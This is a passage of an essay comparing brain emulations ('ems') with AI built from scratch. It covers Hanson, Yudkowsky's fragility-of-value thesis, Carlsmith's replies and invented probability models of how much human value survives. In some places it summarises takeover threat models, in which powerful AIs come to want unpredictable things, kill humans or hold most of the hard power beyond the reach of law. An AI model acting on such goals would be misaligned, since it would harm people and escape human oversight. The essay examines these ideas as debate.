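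Others have argued that the world would be safer if emulation came first. In a 2017 paper in *Informatica*, Daniel Eth compared emulation with AI built from scratch and AI based loosely on the brain. He preferred emulation because ems would keep safeguards such as compassion, and because faster and more intelligent people might manage the later creation of other AI more safely.

Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg wrote in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that ems would probably be safer if they arrived early, because slower computers would make the change more gradual. They thought the risk would also depend heavily on whether owners could keep their computers secure. By this reasoning, ems that arrived after a huge expansion in computing would seem riskier, unless each one needed so many chips that their numbers still grew slowly.

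Nick Bostrom pointed out in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that developing ems first might not avoid the risks of other AI. The world would have to survive the arrival of ems and then, quite possibly, a second transition to AI built from scratch. Suppose, for illustration, that going directly to such AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of ems carries a 5% risk. The em route would then be safer overall only if the second transition carried a risk below about 16%, since 1 − 0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 0.20.

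Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, made a similar point in a comment on Alexander's review. He wrote that fast-thinking ems would find safety work easier, but they would also compete fiercely with one another, and people might have modified some to hold strange and unethical values. He called the scenario gloomy.

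## Is human value fragile, and how much of it can AI inherit?

Hanson counts a future that keeps more human features as a larger legacy, even if many others are lost. For people who care about the value of what survives, a larger legacy is better only if keeping some human features without the others is worth something. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Hanson's former co-blogger, argued in 2009 that it may be worth almost nothing.

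### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claimed that a future will contain almost nothing valuable unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. He still expected a good future to be unlike the present, full of strange beings whose pleasures and projects nobody today could understand.

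His best-known example is boredom. A mind that had almost every human value but wasn't bothered by repetition might find the single best experience available and replay it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that wants the feeling of discovery or friendship without the real thing, and one that makes real discoveries but feels nothing, though he admits he doesn't know whether the last is possible. He thinks the loss of any one of several values could ruin the future, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

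Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent mind without boredom wouldn't see repetition as a mistake, because it would judge repetition by its own goals. He doesn't expect practical needs to give it a sense of boredom either. An efficient agent has to explore for a while, but most such agents would then stick with the best option they had found. He thinks the human wish for novelty for its own sake is an accident of how evolution built people.

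The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has looked for a more formal reason to believe the thesis. Suppose two rankings of possible outcomes, the true one and a slightly wrong one, mostly agree about ordinary cases. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger space for the outcome that scores highest on the wrong ranking. If the two rankings are no longer correlated in that larger space, the outcome it finds will on average be no better than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing.

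Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a proof, because someone would still have to show when and why the correlation breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of small difference. Deleting boredom, for example, is a drastic change to one value. A mind half as easily bored as a person would probably still make a varied future.

Hanson commented under the essay that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or whether good values only became unlikely in the stage after ours. Yudkowsky replied that people who call evolution's winding path fortunate are judging it by the values it gave them. That reply explains why humans approve of their own values, but it doesn't show that other paths lead to worthless outcomes.

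In that discussion, Yudkowsky also roughly rated an evolved alien species as very likely to have something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely to have a human sort of boredom, and unlikely to have a sense of humour. He lowered the first two ratings by one step each for an AI that grew out of self-improving code or that careless programmers had made. Neither case covers a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

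### What fragility would mean for ems

Although the exchange was not about ems, the thesis greatly strengthens the case for the first ems over other AI. A faithful em starts with the detailed inheritance that Yudkowsky demands. It gets boredom, humour and friendship from the scanned brain, without anyone having to list or define them. Developers who build AI from scratch have to put in every essential value by design or training.

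The fragility of human value also makes any later change to ems more dangerous. If employers can edit ems, one of the first products they might want is a clerk who never tires of the same task. The edit that makes such a clerk could remove boredom, the value in Yudkowsky's example.

An example with invented figures shows how much the thesis changes the comparison. Suppose a worthwhile future needs five particular features, and each survives independently with a probability equal to the share of features retained in the earlier model, which was 43% on the em path and 30% on the direct path. The chance that all five survive is then 0.43⁵ ≈ 1.5% on the em path and 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% on the direct path. The em path is about six times more likely to preserve all five, but both futures would almost certainly be worthless.

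Just before the em era ends, the figure is (0.9 × 0.8)⁵ ≈ 19%. Related features would probably survive or disappear together, which would raise all three numbers. Even so, someone who accepts the thesis should care much more about prolonging the em era, or controlling what follows it, than about making somewhat more survive afterwards.

For Hanson's own argument, though, losing boredom would be only one loss among many.

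### Would the same reasoning condemn our grandchildren?

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares. Hanson (2025) summarised their case in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, published the same day as the book. In his summary, they argue that we can tell little from a mind's training about what it will want in new circumstances, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream. So nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful, and most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us. Valuable states of mind are also rare, so the AIs would probably have little value themselves.

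Hanson objects that nothing in this reasoning is specific to AI. Human descendants will also change through selection and training, and become more powerful than their ancestors. By the same reasoning, they would want unpredictable things, feel no joy and kill anyone weaker. He concludes that the argument proves "way too much". If he is right, the argument would apply to ems too, since competition would change them.

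One of two answers Hanson had heard to this is that AI might change much faster than other descendants. He replied that culture would change human values quite quickly anyway, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than the rate of events the creatures themselves experience. This fits his habit of measuring legacy in economic doublings. But clock time matters to anyone who hopes to correct a change. People living at ordinary speed might have months to respond to a shift that people in a slower world could argue about for centuries. They would have the same trouble with fast-running ems.

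The other answer is that human desires are less pliable than an AI's. Hanson thinks the difference is much smaller, because culture makes people quite pliable. A reader of another of his posts pointed out that nobody can directly read and rewrite a living brain. The reader wrote that it is sadly easy to convince a human that he is Jesus, but very hard to convince him that he is the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had roughly produced the bridge belief in a version of its model Claude in 2024. An em would lose this protection, because its whole brain is a file that somebody could edit.

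In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson also doubts that joy is rare, that training predicts nothing, and that people lose all influence early on. People might instead observe AIs for a long time and reward the behavior they like. A commenter replied that a competent engineer can improve an engine's design, but random changes to the blueprint will surely ruin it. On this view, a change is dangerous when nobody who cares about the result is directing it. That could also describe much of human cultural change, so the comparison doesn't justify treating AI as a special case.

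The claim about prediction led to an exchange when a reader reposted the review in January 2026. Falk Lieder argued that the taste for artificial sweeteners was predictable, because evolution gives animals detectors that respond to only a few features of the things that help them survive, so a new substance with those features will set them off. On his view, developers might foresee similar failures in AI and prevent them. Erich Grunewald answered that this doesn't explain a peacock's tail, let alone poetry, chess, comedy or monasticism.

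Grunewald has the stronger argument about detailed prediction. But poetry and comedy are also among the things people would most like to preserve. If nobody could have predicted them from natural selection, an unpredictable result can still be valuable.

### The charge of "othering"

Hanson argues that people who fear AI more than they fear future humans are "othering" it, treating it as an enemy because it is different. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (January 2024), Carlsmith separates this accusation into two claims, that AIs will resemble us more than worried people expect and that future humans will resemble us less.

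Carlsmith is unconvinced by the first claim because people like Yudkowsky don't object to silicon minds and are generally happy to care about an AI that can feel. He adds that some differences justify fear, such as another person's willingness to murder. Hanson expects AIs to think and act roughly like humans because developers will fit them into human jobs, and he expects law and social pressure to restrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer humanlike values from the fact that AIs will do human jobs. He also doubts that laws protecting humans would still work if AIs held most of the hard power.

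Carlsmith takes the second claim more seriously. Suppose that human values would drift so far, even without AI, that we would find the result worthless. He says this would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to want more control over human change as well, rather than a reason to worry less about AI.

Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith answers that almost any creature is glad to have the values it has, so our gladness proves nothing. The relevant question is whether the Greeks, after thinking it over, would be glad that we have our values. They might be, if someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong. Hanson can't easily use this defence of value change, because he denies that reason did much to change people's values. Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2016, thought that Hanson exaggerates how much people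 have changed.

In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith asks whether the fragility thesis also applies to other humans. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of bliss, or a happy life inside an experience machine. Yudkowsky's examples imply that these friends would destroy nearly all value if they ran the universe. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want to eliminate suffering, agree about most everyday matters. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. If every small difference in values were this destructive, people would have to distrust everyone else, and even their later selves. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks a great many humans would do much better.

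His question raises a problem for anyone who prefers ems because value is fragile, since nearly everyone alive today would be relying on copies of strangers to preserve what they value. If small differences ruin everything, those copies are not much safer than other AI. If value is robust enough for strangers to preserve it, AI trained on human culture might preserve it too.

Some of Hanson's critics argue that all human brains share something essential that training can't copy. They say that raising children works because the brain's structure and growth limit what a child can become, and that AI has no such limits. One of them thought that a digital human might solve much of the problem of controlling AI.

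### Is preferring ems a loyalty to one's species?

Some utilitarians suspect that the preference for ems has no such basis. One argued that people who value simulated humans but not other AI are still favoring their own species, and merely count faithful digital copies of evolved beings as part of it. An impartial observer would instead judge by how well the lives go.

This is a fair criticism of someone who would choose the em even if both minds felt and wanted exactly the same things. But others may prefer ems because they think humour, friendship or feeling is more likely to survive in them, and evidence could change that belief.

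In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, James Hughes (2026) argues that the danger from new minds depends on how they come about. The bioethicist Nick Agar feared that human enhancement would create a hostile alien overclass. Hughes, who has defended enhancement against Agar for years, still rejects that fear where people change gradually and democratically, but he thinks it fits the creation of "completely alien machine minds". Ems fit neither case well. Their minds would be human, but the arrival of trillions of them within a few years would not be gradual and probably would not be democratic.

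### AIs as descendants

Hanson has moved towards a wider idea of who counts as family. In his August 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he argued that AIs are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for behaviour in that person and in later generations. For at least ten thousand years, he says, most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. Because people want AIs that can share their world, developers are giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, love, art, law and liberty. AIs that help build later AIs will tend to pass these on.

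He then appeals to natural selection, which favours creatures that are wary of rivals but indulgent towards their descendants, even strange ones. Since advanced AIs don't exist yet and will come from us, he thinks fearing them as rivals is an evolutionary mistake.

Some readers called this a crazy metaphor. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson replied that he was using a technical term from the general theory of Darwinian selection. In this sense, a descendant is anything that resembles an earlier thing because that thing caused it, and that tends to cause similar things in turn. Even a pebble knocked along by another pebble counts, though it inherits very little and soon stops. A novel is a better example because it resembles its author in some ways and may lead other people to write similar books.

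Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to other descendants and can spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these standards, since they are already inheriting "pretty much everything about our culture that they are capable of inheriting".

Some of Hanson's readers disagreed. One wrote that people love their biological children because of instinct and tradition, and that applying the same word to AI doesn't make people love it. Another argued that AIs are a poor way to spread creatures like us, since they don't think as we do and lack our brains and bodies. A third asked why anyone should care about succeeding by natural selection's standard, since the distant ancestors of mice are all extinct and gained nothing from mice coming later. Caplan had made a related complaint on Econlib seven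 years before the Quillette article. He thought Hanson's counting of ems as descendants was a philosophical commitment, not a finding of social science.

These objections undermine Hanson's attempt to derive a duty from a definition, but they do less to weaken his factual claim that AI now inherits a great deal of culture. His later argument narrows the gap between ems and other AI, but by his own first standard ems would still rank higher, because a scanned brain passes on more features.

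Hanson seems to have lost interest in the difference between ems and AI built from scratch. In *AI is Acceleration* (February 2026), he argued that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI may bring sooner. He referred to "AIs (or ems)" as if the choice made little difference to his point. Elsewhere he has suggested that either kind of digital mind could restore healthy cultural evolution if people let it develop its own culture. He still presents the em scenario, as he did at a 2026 meeting in Puerto Rico. In September 2026, he published a post called *Don't Other AIs*. His statements from 2025 and 2026 discussed here neither repeat nor withdraw the advice to hope for ems first.

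### What training on human culture does to the comparison

A system that learns from human writing starts out much more like us than the software Hanson had in mind in 2016. If training on human culture raises the share retained on the direct path from 30% to 50%, that path leaves a larger legacy than ems do, at 43%.

But the AI that later replaces ems might also have learned from human culture. The share that survives the switch from ems, which is 60% in the model, could then rise as well.

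| Invented case | Direct path | Share surviving the switch from ems | Em path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI learns little from culture | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Training helps only the direct path | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Training helps both paths | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

If the direct path preserves 50% of human value, the em path preserves more only if the later switch to AI keeps more than about 69% of what remains, since 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69. That is demanding, though perhaps not absurd. Developers in an em society could train AI on records from our time and their own, and they might understand those records better than a machine would. But most of their newer material would describe em life.

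Whether training raises the direct figure that far depends on what people count. Languages, jokes, legal ideas and styles of argument pass into such systems fairly easily. Carlsmith's doubt about inferring human values from human roles applies to the rest, because an AI can learn to write about love without being attached to anyone.

AI may also lose some of what it first inherits from us. One reader of Hanson's posts expected competition to remove real kindness from AIs and leave only the ability to fake it. Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, likewise described Hanson's AIs as "deformed and misshapen descendants" that would have something in common with us for a while. To be fair to ems, we should therefore compare both paths after the same amount of economic change, including whatever AI has lost since its first generation.

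### What only a brain scan would carry

An em would carry one person's private memories and unrecorded habits, whereas a text-trained system blends that person's writings with those of millions of others. For people who are never scanned, this difference matters mainly because a whole person is coherent in a way that a collection of writings may not be.

A scan would also copy motives that people don't mention or don't know they have. A good model can learn from traces in text to predict what envy, shame and loyalty make people do, but an em would have these motives itself, and they would affect what it did even in situations no writer ever described. Grunewald's examples of chess and comedy suggest why this could matter. An AI can learn about both from books, but an em would also have whatever in human nature made people invent them, and might invent something equally unexpected.

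Feeling is the most important thing that ems might keep and AI might lack, and also the least certain. Hanson writes in *AI is Acceleration* that we have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that the architecture of current artificial neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious, though they don't rule out artificial consciousness. If they are right, ems might keep something that today's AI lacks, as long as simulating a brain's structure on a chip reproduces what matters about it.

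Taylor Belrose, a former AI researcher, argues in *AIs are not people* (2026) that software can never be conscious because people can copy, reset and repeat it endlessly, while a living thing changes in ways that nobody can undo. Ems can also be copied and reset, and Hanson's em economy depends on this. On this view, an em would have no more feeling than any other program, however much of the person it preserved.
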